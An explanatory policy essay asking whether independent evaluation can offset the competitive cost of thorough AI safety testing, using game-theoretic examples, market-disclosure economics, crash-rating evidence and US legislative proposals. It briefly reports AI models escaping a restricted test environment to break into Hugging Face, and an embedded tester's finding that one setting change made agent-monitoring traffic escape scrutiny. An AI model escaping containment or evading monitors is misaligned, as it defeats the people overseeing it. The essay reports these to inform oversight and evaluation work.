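# Can Independent Evaluation Remove the Competitive Penalty for Thorough Safety Testing?

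## Why testing thoroughly can be a losing move

In third-party evaluation, a body that neither builds nor sells a product tests it, or checks its developer's tests and safety practices. Outside inspectors have long examined banks, drug factories and nuclear plants. The practice is new in artificial intelligence (AI), and some of its advocates hope it will ease a competitive problem. A developer that tests a new model thoroughly spends money and staff time and releases the model later. A rival that tests less than it would without competitors may reach customers first. Developers that expect this of one another may all test less than they would like, even those that take the risks seriously.

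### What testing costs

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), three researchers then at OpenAI, wrote that careful development requires a company to curate data, test the system, study its likely effects on society and sometimes do new research to make it reliable. This work takes money and time, and the company may also give up revenue, for example by declining to build a lucrative facial-recognition product. Delay is most harmful to a company where being first is valuable. The first company into a market can patent its methods or keep them secret, make it hard for customers to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers before its competitors do. Companies that compete indefinitely to stay ahead have the same reason to hurry, especially when the gap between them is small.

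Askell and colleagues were not sure that being first is an advantage in AI. A latecomer can copy the leader's research, learn from how the leader's product fared and wait for regulators to decide, and some studies of business history find that these benefits often outweigh those of going first. They therefore presented their analysis as a pessimistic case, which applies when being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

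OpenAI has since published some figures on how much time and computing power its precautions took. In July 2026 its models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Soon afterwards OpenAI found that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the newest models meant for release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored, and described "great cost and delays to frontier research". *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on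 28 August and that parts of Astra's development and release were delayed by several weeks. These figures cover security engineering as well as testing, so testing alone accounts for less.

A delay of a few weeks can matter commercially. Days before OpenAI announced its pause, its rival Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the two companies might now release models on different timetables while both prepared to go public. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that how long and rigorous such efforts were would depend partly on market pressure.

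### A game with two developers

A small game with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Developers A and B are about to release competing products, and each decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to test thoroughly or cut testing short. If both test thoroughly, they share a market for safe products and each gets 6. If both cut testing short, they still share the market, but the products are riskier and customers are warier, so each gets 3. If only one cuts testing short, it releases first and gets 8, while the other gets 1. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

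| | B tests | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A cuts | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B tests, A gets 6 by testing and 8 by cutting. If B cuts, A gets 1 by testing and 3 by cutting. Cutting gives A 2 more either way, so it is what game theorists call a dominant strategy. B faces the same payoffs, so both cut and each gets 3, although both would prefer the 6 they would each get if both tested. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma.

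Trusting B to test does not give A a reason to test. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will test. A's expected payoff is 6*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 5*p* if it tests and 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 5*p* if it cuts, so cutting is better by 2 whatever *p* is. Even if A were certain that B would test, it would get 8 by cutting and 6 by testing.

Askell and colleagues call the result a race to the bottom on safety. Each company ends up in about the same competitive position it would have held anyway, but with a more dangerous product. Drug makers also gain from speed, yet they do not all race in this way. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulators, courts and customers have made safety failures expensive for the companies that cause them.

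Now suppose that the lone cutter shares in the harm it causes, through lawsuits, lost customers or its managers' regret, so that its payoff falls from 8 to 5. The other payoffs stay the same, since the 3 for mutual cutting already reflects a market full of poorly tested products. A now does better by testing if B tests (6 versus 5), but still does better by cutting if B cuts (3 versus 1). A therefore no longer has a dominant strategy, and its best choice is to do whatever B does. There are two stable outcomes, one in which both test and one in which both cut.

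This second game is a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Testing still gives A an expected 1 + 5*p*, but cutting now gives it 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 2*p*. Testing is better once *p* exceeds two-thirds, so a developer that is more than two-thirds sure its rival will test will also test, without any reward or threat.

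### Which game are developers in?

Much of the dispute over third-party evaluation is about whether developers are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, a credible report from an evaluator that the rival has tested is enough to make testing a developer's best choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, the developer still does better by skipping tests after getting that report, so someone has to change the payoffs.

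Whether the lone cutter's payoff is nearer 8 or 5 depends on how much of the harm it bears. Askell and colleagues give several reasons to expect it to bear little. Buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, and the victims of a failure may be people who never bought the product. A large enough disaster could also cost more than the company can pay. However, they do not believe that companies care only about profit. They treat that assumption as a worst case and note that employees at technology firms have objected to harmful uses of their work.

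Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risk has traces of both games. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, early versions committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. The April version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), attributes the change to a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others pressed on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace. So far, this is how a company reasons when it expects to be the only one testing.

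An appendix to the same policy describes a situation closer to a stag hunt. In it, Anthropic commits to matching its competitors' safety measures, and to delaying development for as long as that takes, if it has strong evidence that all competitors at the same level can show they have contained catastrophic risk. A profit-seeking company would have reason to keep such a promise in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma. The promise is untested, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the condition holds. An outside evaluator might supply that information. Anthropic's (2026) change notes for the policy, which run to version 3.3 of May 2026, list no revision of these terms.

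OpenAI's pause fits poorly with the bleaker view, since a player in the first game never slows down alone. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking risks. But OpenAI acted just after a damaging break-in, and it resumed its largest run within the month. Anthropic denied that it was neglecting anything. An observer cannot infer the payoffs from one episode like this.

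### Five conditions that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues put the matter in general terms. Write *a* for what a developer gets when both test, *b* for the lone tester's payoff, *c* for the lone cutter's and *d* for what each gets when both cut. Testing is the better choice when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

Five factors make this easier to satisfy, one for each quantity in the inequality.

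| Factor | Meaning | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each developer thinks it likelier that the other will test | *p* rises |
| Shared upside | Both gain more when both test | The 6 rises |
| Low exposure | A lone tester loses less | The 1 rises |
| Low advantage | A lone cutter gains less | The 8 (or 5) falls |
| Shared downside | Both suffer more when both cut | The 3 falls |

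In the stag hunt, moving any one of the four payoffs by one point in the right direction lowers the confidence a developer needs from two-thirds to one-half. In the prisoner's dilemma, cutting remains dominant after any single change of that size. Askell and colleagues note more generally that any change to the payoffs or to trust that would solve a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse.

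The factors also affect one another. If customers start to pay more for safe products, each developer has more reason to test and to expect its rival to test. Each developer's trust can then strengthen the other's, and a loss of trust can spread in the same way. Close competition makes cooperation harder, because a developer just behind the leader gains more by cutting its testing while the leader tests.

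They admit that their model is simple. Real testing comes in degrees, and a company may do too little of it without meaning to. The model also covers only one round, and cooperation is usually easier when play is repeated. In practice, a developer may be unable to tell whether its rival has kept its word, so they recommend opening AI development to outside scrutiny. This could raise trust, make it less dangerous for a company to test thoroughly when its rival doesn't, and reduce the profit from cutting testing while its rival tests thoroughly.

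### How an outsider can change the first game

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer always gets exactly 2 more by cutting testing short than by testing thoroughly, and one way for an outsider to close that gap is to penalize cutting. An expected loss of 2 lowers the payoffs for cutting from 8 to 6 and from 3 to 1, the same as those for testing, and any larger loss makes testing the dominant strategy. The expected loss is the penalty multiplied by the detection rate, which is the probability that an evaluator finds out a developer has cut testing short. The penalty must therefore be at least 4 if the detection rate is one-half, and at least 20 if it is one in ten. An evaluator normally provides only the detection, while customers, courts or regulators have to impose the penalty.

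A reward for verified testing would instead raise the tester's payoffs. A bonus of 2 lifts them from 6 to 8 and from 1 to 3, which again gives testing and cutting the same payoffs. Buyers might provide the bonus by paying higher prices, or insurers by charging lower premiums. The tester has to receive it even when its rival has cut testing and reached the market first, which is when customers are hardest to win.

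The third way is a rule that removes the option to cut testing. If neither developer may release a product that has not passed the tests, the only outcome left in the table is the one in which each gets 6. The rule must cover both developers, because if it binds only A, A gets 1 and B gets 8.

Weaker measures affect the two games differently. An expected penalty of 1 does not change a developer's best choice in the prisoner's dilemma, because the payoff from cutting tests is still 1 higher than the payoff from testing thoroughly. In the stag hunt, the same penalty makes testing the better choice for a developer that is more than one-third confident its rival will test, down from two-thirds without the penalty.

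### What evaluators do

Third-party evaluation includes several kinds of work, which differ in how much they can reveal about a developer that cuts corners. The terms for this work are not settled. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" for confirming a particular claim, "evaluation" for measuring the properties of a system or the organisation behind it, and "assessment" for either. Here, "evaluation" refers to all of this work.

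The most familiar kind of independent evaluation is testing the product itself. An evaluator gets access to a model, usually through the same kind of interface that customers use, and tests it with methods the evaluator chooses, including deliberate attempts to get round its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, distinguishes this from work in which outsiders only supply the developer with expertise or labour, for instance by designing a specialised biology test. Product testing can uncover a dangerous ability, but it is a poor guide to how carefully the developer looked for one, since a model may pass even if its developer did very little testing.

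Checking the developer's own tests, which the Frontier Model Forum calls confirmation, is more relevant to the question. Assessors can rerun the tests, examine their design, or review the developer's reasoning from the results to the conclusion that a model is safe. Examining the design might mean asking whether a quiz on pathogens measures the ability to build a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. According to the Forum, rerunning tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and some results depend on trade secrets or equipment that a company cannot safely share. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* is an example of confirmation. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic with access to five passages omitted from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and the company's answers to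 more than two dozen questions.

Besides individual models, an auditor examines the developer's practices and records, such as its information security, its internal use of unreleased models and how it makes safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for such audits. The first matches current best practice in AI, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors cannot yet carry out the third and fourth. Only at the fourth could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company, so for now a developer determined to hide that it has cut testing short has some chance of succeeding.

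Embedded evaluators go furthest inside a developer, normally working on its premises with access close to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first two attempts. In March 2026 a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company. Among other flaws, the tester found that changing one software setting caused the system to mislabel the agents' traffic, which made the traffic much less likely to be monitored. METR judged this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. That summer METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, though they could not query the model involved. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have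 since promised to host embedded evaluators.

Hosting evaluators takes time from engineers, lawyers and managers who have other work, and the evaluators may need vetting, company laptops and escorts. Charnock and colleagues expect the benefits to substantially outweigh these burdens. But they warn that as long as participation is voluntary, well-meaning developers take on legal and reputational risks that those that don't participate avoid. Brundage and colleagues see the same danger in audits that only some companies undergo.

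In the running example, suppose a developer that tests also invites an evaluator, which lowers its payoff by half a point, while a developer that cuts testing doesn't invite one. The tester's payoffs drop to 5.5 and 0.5, and the reward or expected penalty needed to make testing worthwhile rises from 2 to 2.5. If both developers lost the half point whether or not they tested, the amount needed would stay at 2.

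## The case for making safety visible through outside evaluation

Some supporters of third-party evaluation think developers cut testing short largely because nobody outside the company can tell. If credible evaluations showed which developers test thoroughly, these supporters argue, customers, insurers and investors would favour those developers, and governments would not need to require the testing. The argument comes from the economics of markets in which sellers know more than buyers.

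### When buyers cannot see quality

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to show how a market can fail when buyers can't judge quality. An owner knows whether a car is sound or a "lemon", but a buyer can't tell, and so offers a price that reflects the average car on sale. That price is too low for the owners of the best cars, and some of them withdraw. The average quality then falls, the price falls with it, and more good cars leave the market.

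The same thing can happen to tested products. Suppose three developers sell similar AI products after different amounts of testing. The prices and costs below are invented and use a different scale from the payoffs in the two-developer game.

| Testing | Worth to an informed buyer | Cost to the developer | Profit if buyers can see the quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Partial | 60 | 50 | 10 |
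| Minimal | 30 | 20 | 10 |

Buyers who can't tell the products apart pay the average value, 60. The thorough developer would lose 10 on every sale, so it leaves the market. The two remaining products are worth 45 on average, but the partly tested one costs its developer 50, so that developer leaves too. Only the barely tested product remains, at a price of 30.

Car owners in Akerlof's market cannot change the quality of their cars, but an AI developer can choose how much to test. Instead of leaving the market, the thorough developer can switch to minimal testing and save 50 per sale. But if buyers could see the quality, thorough testing would be the most profitable of the three choices.

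### How silence becomes a bad sign

Developers might even reveal their quality without being asked. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made this argument about sellers in separate 1981 papers. MIT lecture notes call it the "full disclosure principle" and describe it as roughly the inverse of the lemons problem. Economists also call it unravelling, because one seller after another has to disclose.

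Suppose the three products already exist, each developer knows how good its own product is, and an evaluator can prove it to buyers for free. If every developer stays silent, each product sells for 60. The thorough developer can get 90 by disclosing, so it does. Buyers now infer that a silent developer has done partial or minimal testing, and they offer 45. The partial tester can get 60 by disclosing, so it does. Only the minimal tester is still silent, and buyers offer it 30, the same price it would get by disclosing.

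The argument depends on claims that buyers can verify. If the minimal tester could obtain the same report as the thorough one, buyers would learn nothing from it. The argument also depends on buyers noticing when a report is missing and suspecting the reason. If they kept valuing every product without a report at 60, the minimal tester could go on selling its product for twice what it is worth.

Disclosure must be cheap as well. If a report cost 20, the thorough developer would still buy one and keep 70 of its price of 90. The partial tester would keep only 40, so it would stay silent and get 45 instead. Buyers also have to know that a developer has results to disclose, since some developers may avoid testing to have none.

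### Who could supply the reward

In the two-developer prisoner's dilemma, cutting testing yields 2 more than testing, whatever the rival does. Sceptical buyers can close this gap by paying more for a verified product and less for an unverified one. If verification raised a tester's payoffs by 1 and its absence lowered a cutter's by 1, both choices would yield 7 if the rival tests and 2 if it cuts. Larger changes would favour testing, before counting the evaluator's costs.

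Businesses and public agencies are the most obvious source of the money. Few hospitals or banks can evaluate an advanced model themselves, and with a shared audit they wouldn't each have to. Brundage and colleagues expect audited developers to have an advantage when competing for contracts, particularly with governments and regulated industries. A customer could also cite the audit in court as evidence that it had taken reasonable care.

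Insurers could charge less to cover audited developers and the businesses that use their models. Some insurers have started to exclude AI-related harm from their policies because the risks are new, potentially catastrophic and hard to estimate. Audits would give insurers data to set prices. Investors could also offer cheaper capital to a developer whose safety claims an outsider had checked.

A good audit might also help a developer recruit and keep people who object to harmful uses of their work, but this benefit is less certain and harder to value than an insurance premium.

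A lower insurance premium or a purchasing rule that excluded unaudited products would help a careful developer even if a faster rival had already signed up many of its customers.

### Audits as the source of proof

*Frontier AI Auditing* applies this reasoning to companies building the most capable models. Brundage and colleagues argue that such a company has a conflict of interest when it judges its own product, because it is also trying to improve capabilities, move fast and win customers. Managers may press a safety team to narrow its tests or approve a release early. The market makes this worse in the way Akerlof described, because careful developers pay more for safety while less careful ones can make similar claims at lower cost.

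In their view, publishing everything would not solve the problem, because some details are trade secrets or could help an attacker, and others mean little to non-experts. An auditor could examine the confidential evidence and publish a conclusion that outsiders can rely on, which would make the claim verifiable in the sense used in the unravelling argument.

How much a buyer can infer from an audit depends on its depth. Brundage and colleagues estimate the costs of their four levels of assurance, but describe these estimates as highly uncertain.

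| Level | Duration and access | Estimated cost | What auditors still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model and some internal information | $300,000–600,000 | Most of the company's account of itself |
| 2 | Months; deeper access to models, internal records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | That the samples are typical and the company is not deceiving them |
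| 3 | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine any process | Several million dollars a year | That the monitoring works and nobody has tampered with the hardware |
| 4 | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections and tamper-evident records | Several million dollars a year | Little, apart from unknown methods of evasion and undiscovered flaws in well-studied cryptography |

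At the first level, a careful developer and a careless one might receive similar reports. In the three-product example, suppose thorough and partial testing both earn a pass. Buyers then pay 75, the average of 90 and 60, for any product that passes. The thorough developer earns 5 and the partial tester earns 25, so developers would do just enough testing to pass.

Level 2 comes closer to what the argument needs. Auditors at this level rerun a sample of the company's tests, confirm that the model they examined is the one customers receive, and compare written policies with what staff do. They could catch a developer that reported only its favourable results, though probably not one that hid a whole project. The fee is small next to the cost of building an advanced model. If a release had to wait for the audit, the months of delay would be a heavier burden, although auditors can do some of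 the work while development continues.

Brundage and colleagues also discuss how to create demand for audits. They cite Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation, as evidence that companies will pay for certification when people avoid products without it. They want governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks, so that everyone knows who would bear a loss. They recommend that public agencies require audits when they buy AI, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence. But they doubt that markets alone will be enough, because some developers may see a short-term advantage in cutting corners and others have little interest in business customers.

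### Models in which users check first

Several researchers have modelled what happens when users adopt only products that someone else vouches for. They use evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread because players copy whoever is doing better. This approach does not assume that people reason perfectly.

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users, developers and regulators, and notes that a government might delegate the regulator's job to private auditors. Users decide whether to adopt a product, developers whether to pay for safety, and regulators whether to pay for effective enforcement. In the basic version, regulators are funded whenever users adopt, however badly they do their job. Regulators therefore always do better by not paying for effective enforcement, and a heavier fine for unsafe developers doesn't change that.

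Safe development can spread if users refuse to adopt when the regulator has a bad reputation. In one set of simulations, a regulator received 4 when users adopted and paid 0.5 to regulate effectively. With safe developers and users like these, a diligent regulator therefore kept 3.5, while a negligent one got nothing. Developers then paid 0.5 for safety to avoid a fine of 1.5, and safe development spread. When effective regulation cost 5, more than the funding it brought in, safe development at best rose and fell in cycles, and only if regulators also earned a large enough reward for catching unsafe developers.

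This result only partly supports the information view. Discerning users keep the regulator honest, but the fine makes developers comply. Without the fine, a safe developer in this model would always earn 0.5 less than an unsafe one.

In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) left out fines. Users in their model can pay for a reliable news outlet, follow an unreliable one whose advice is no better than a coin toss, or ignore the news and either always adopt or never adopt. An unsafe developer loses only the customers that the reliable outlet warns away.

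Their payoffs imply a simple condition for safety to pay. Let *s* be the share of users who follow the reliable outlet, *q* the probability that its verdict is correct, *b* the developer's gain from a sale and *c* the extra cost of safety. The outlet's followers adopt a safe product with probability *q* and an unsafe one with probability 1 − *q*. All other users treat the two products alike. A developer therefore does better by being safe when

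*s* × (2*q* − 1) × *b* > *c*.

With the default values of 0.9 for *q*, 0.4 for *b* and 0.1 for *c*, safety becomes worthwhile once about 31 percent of users follow the reliable outlet. Safety can therefore be worthwhile even if most users ignore it. If the outlet were right only 60 percent of the time, safety would not be worthwhile even if every user followed the outlet.

Their simulations show the same sensitivity. With the other settings at their defaults, cooperation collapsed when safety cost more than about 0.25 or reliable news more than about 0.35. Even under favourable conditions, behaviour often cycled. Developers became safe, users stopped paying for news, unsafe products returned, and users started checking again. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues also tried more than a million starting mixes of strategies. In 38.6 percent of them, every developer ended up unsafe and no user adopted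 anything. However, smaller simulated populations, in which players sometimes tried a new strategy at random, could recover from that state.

*Trust or Check?* (2026) reaches a related conclusion with a model in which trusting a developer means checking on it less often. If users trust developers completely, developers can shift more and more risk onto them. Making checks easier helps prevent this, and a shared evaluator could do that because users would not each have to investigate for themselves. These models address competition less fully. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that theirs does not fully capture the race between AI companies.

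### What crash ratings did to cars

Car crash ratings are a long-running real-world test of whether published safety information works. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by American insurers, began rating new cars in 1995. It grades them "good", "acceptable", "marginal" or "poor" in several kinds of crash and gives the best performers its Top Safety Pick award. The ratings go beyond what federal law requires, so a carmaker can legally sell a poorly rated car.

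The IIHS award seems to increase sales. Safer cars may also be better in other ways, so comparing the sales of winners and losers would not isolate the award's effect. Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, avoided this problem by using IIHS's annual changes to its criteria. Because of these changes, one car can win and another with the same test results can lose if they came out in different years.

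Duong and Scott examined new-car registrations in Texas from 2014 to 2019, controlling for the results of eight tests. They found that the award raised demand for a model by about 11 percent, enough to lift a typical model's market share from 0.6 to 0.66 percent. Some of the gain probably came from advertising, since carmakers and dealers promote the award.

By contrast, an earlier study, *Crash Test Dummies?* (Pruitt and Hoffer, 2004), found that broadcasts of IIHS crash tests on the American television programme *Dateline* affected neither market shares nor share prices. Pruitt and Hoffer suggested that the way the programme presented the tests might be one reason. An award that every dealer can advertise is easier for a buyer to use than a television report.

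Carmakers also substantially redesigned an unusually large number of models in 1995, after IIHS had announced its programme, according to *Do Vehicle Crash Tests Save Lives?* (2014), a conference abstract. Among cars designed before that year, newer designs did no better in the test than older ones, but results improved steadily among those designed afterwards.

The same study examined accidents between 1991 and 2011 in which at least one driver died. To allow for carmakers timing redesigns around the new test, it used the year when each model would normally have been due for a redesign. Driver deaths in head-on collisions showed no trend across pre-1995 designs but fell across later ones. The later trend implied a 10 percent reduction in such deaths over the period, about a fifth of the actual decline.

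IIHS's own estimate is much larger in scope. Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026) estimated in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* that the program saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024, for $600 million in contributions from insurers. That is how many more people they calculated would have died if the share of cars rated "good" in each test had never risen. They did not adjust for drivers' age or vehicle weight, and they credited the improvements to IIHS rather than to government tests and standards mainly because of when each was introduced. The total is therefore less certain than the evidence that designs changed.

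That evidence is strong for some tests. IIHS introduced a side-impact test in 2003, and by about 2012 some 90 percent of the cars it rated earned a "good" rating. But a rating can become less informative as more cars score well. GAO's *Vehicle Safety*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that scores in the government's separate rating programme had risen so much that vehicles differed little. Evaluators then have to make the test harder if they want carmakers to keep improving.

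Ratings can therefore change what companies build, though the effect on sales was modest relative to the payoffs in the two-developer game. Suppose verification raised a tester's payoffs by 11 percent, from 6 to 6.66 and from 1 to 1.11. In the prisoner's dilemma, cutting would still yield a higher payoff in both cases. In the stag hunt, a developer would need to be only about 53 percent sure that its rival would test, down from 67 percent.

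### Buyers who care more about capability

Buying a safe car protects the buyer's own family, but the worst risks of an AI system, such as help with a biological weapon, fall on people who never bought it. Buyers may care mostly about what the system can do. If they would pay nothing extra to reduce those risks, even a perfect audit would earn the developer no reward for reducing them.

Research on cars supports this worry. Liu, Ranjan and Shiller (2020) explain in *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?* that a carmaker decides how much to spend on safety based on the buyers who are undecided between its car and a competitor's. A planner acting for society would also consider the interests of loyal customers and third parties, which may have no effect on sales.

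Better information can even harm other people. Heavy cars protect their occupants but endanger those in the other vehicle. In Duong and Scott's data, an extra 1,000 pounds in the other vehicle raised the risk of death in a collision by about 31 percent of its average level. Both main American rating programmes leave the advantage of weight out of their scores. Duong and Scott estimate that if the scores included it, buyers would choose a car about 7 pounds heavier for every 100 pounds that the average vehicle gained.

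The best reply is that an audit can protect strangers even if buyers care only about themselves. A business wants to know that an AI agent won't delete its files or leak its customers' data. Brundage and colleagues propose that audits cover these dangers together with deliberate misuse, such as attempts to build weapons. A customer that insisted on a full audit for its own protection would then also be paying for a check on risks to everyone else. Car safety ratings are a precedent for choosing a measure with the public in mind. They leave out weight, which avoids rewarding carmakers for a feature that endangers others.

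Other parties also have reasons to care about safety. Governments buy AI and answer to the people it might harm. An insurer that covers a developer's liability to third parties has to pay when the developer's AI harms them. Investors in one developer can lose money when a rival has an accident, as happened in the nuclear industry after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

This reply is more convincing for ordinary failures than for catastrophes. Brundage and colleagues themselves expect insurance to work best for the everyday risks of using AI, and less well for the deeply uncertain risks of developing more powerful models. A premium also would not reflect the part of a disaster's cost that neither the developer nor its insurer could pay. A developer that keeps its most capable model for internal use has no customers for that model who could insist on an audit. Brundage and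 colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence Inc., an AI company that does not prioritize releasing products.

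## The case for a mandatory test that every developer must pass

Advocates of a legal requirement doubt that buyers, insurers and investors will ever reward testing enough to offset what developers gain by skipping it. They want a rule that no covered developer may release a product until it has passed a set evaluation. Their main argument is that no developer would fall behind its rivals if all of them had to wait equally long.

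### What a gate is worth to developers

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a gate removes the option to cut testing and so raises each developer's payoff from 3 to 6. That 6 already accounts for the burden of thorough testing, but a gate adds other burdens, such as paperwork and waiting for an evaluator. If these lower each developer's payoff by *k*, to 6 − *k*, both are still better off with the gate as long as *k* is below 3.

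Neither developer has to trust the other for a mandatory test to work. The penalty for cutting safety tests also matters less, because an evaluator checks every product before release and doesn't have to find out afterwards who skipped them.

The limit of 3 assumes that each developer expects the other to cut. Suppose A thinks B will test voluntarily with probability *p*. Without a gate, A still does best by cutting, with an expected payoff of 3 + 5*p*. The gate would give it 6 − *k*, so it prefers the gate only if *k* is below 3 − 5*p*. If *p* is 0.2, A will accept a gate if *k* is below 2. Once *p* reaches 0.6, A gains nothing from a gate even if *k* is 0, because it has a good chance of being the only one to cut. A careless developer with conscientious rivals therefore has a reason to lobby against the rule. In the stag hunt, a developer that is certain its rival will test already gets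 6, and a gate would only reduce that by *k*.

These sums include only the developers' own interests. People whom an untested product might harm would accept a much higher *k*, but delay also hurts customers waiting for a useful product.

The same logic applies to requirements weaker than a gate. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies, but added in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that "legislation is necessary to make this a requirement of all companies".

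### Two proposals from the heads of AI companies

The chief executives of two leading developers have proposed mandatory tests for their own industry. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, takes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as its model. The FAA must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it. Amodei wants a qualified third party to test every AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three.

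The government could then block or deter the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei would limit this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Either a government agency or private organisations could do the testing. In the private version, which Amodei calls "regulatory markets", the government would authorise the evaluators and inspect their work.

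Anthropic previously backed weaker laws, including one in California and one in New York, that make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. He now considers the risks clear enough for binding rules, mainly because of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model.

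*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026 by Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, proposes a more gradual route. A new American standards body would decide which models count as "frontier" by their scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks. Developers would at first volunteer their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective and robust, frontier models from any country would have to pass them before release in the United States. Models that scored below the frontier threshold would be exempt.

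Hassabis compares this body to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. The industry pays for FINRA, and Hassabis expects AI companies to provide most of the new body's money too, so that it can afford expert staff and enough computing power for large tests. But FINRA's authority rests on a law that requires most brokerage firms to join, whereas participation in Hassabis's body would be voluntary at first. Until the second phase began, a developer that waited 30 days for a review could still lose ground to one that didn't.

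The US government has already acted as an informal gatekeeper. In 2026 it asked OpenAI to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of trusted partners. According to the Center for American Progress, a liberal policy institute, OpenAI told the government who those partners were, and the Trump administration later cleared the model for a broad launch. Such an arrangement can delay a release, but without published criteria a developer can't tell whether its rivals will face the same delay.

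### Three bills before Congress

As of early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter *Transformer*, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. They differ on whether a developer must wait for a pass.

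The FRONTIER Act comes closest to an audit requirement. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, and Trahan revised it in November without Obernolte's formal support. Under the July version, the government would license private "independent verification organizations". According to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill, these organizations would judge whether each of the largest developers had a safety framework that would adequately reduce catastrophic risk if followed. The bill would not set detailed technical standards, and Hashim and colleagues report that the revised version has no binding federal safety standards.

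The July version would also let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, these orders could extend to models used only inside the company. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) explains that a developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Each violation would cost up to $10 million per day, so a developer that defied an order for 30 days could owe $300 million for a single violation. That is a much stronger deterrent than the fine in a draft that preceded the bill, which Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* put at $1 million per violation, about what a single audit at the second of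 Brundage and colleagues' four levels might cost.

Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and create a licensing system. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would again do the evaluations. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does.

They consider the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, the strongest of the three. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal use and release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The regulator could also limit how quickly a company's models gained capabilities, which would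 impose the same pace on every covered developer.

The draft's sponsors also promise civil penalties and would let states adopt stronger protections (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues note that most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately.

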